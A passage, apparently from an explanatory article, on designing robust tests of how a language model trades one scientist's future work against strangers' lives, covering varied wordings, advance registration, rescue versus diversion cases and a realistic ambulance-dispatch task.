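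The researchers would then need to repeat the test with several wordings that state who dies under each option, with the options in both orders, with and without a neutral answer, and with and without reasoning. Small changes in the switching point would not matter much, but if rewording the question moved it from 2 strangers to 100, no single figure would describe how the model values her work. Choosing the wordings before seeing any answers would prevent researchers from selecting the ones that gave a striking result. Khan and colleagues recommend this kind of advance registration.

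Tests should cover rescue and diversion cases separately, since a model's refusal to kill could hide how much weight it gives to the one person's future work.

Finally, the test should include a realistic task, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only available ambulance after reading long case files that mention their jobs in passing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60 percent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Those questions were hypothetical, though, and a model that favours a scientist in a questionnaire may ignore her job when dispatching an ambulance.
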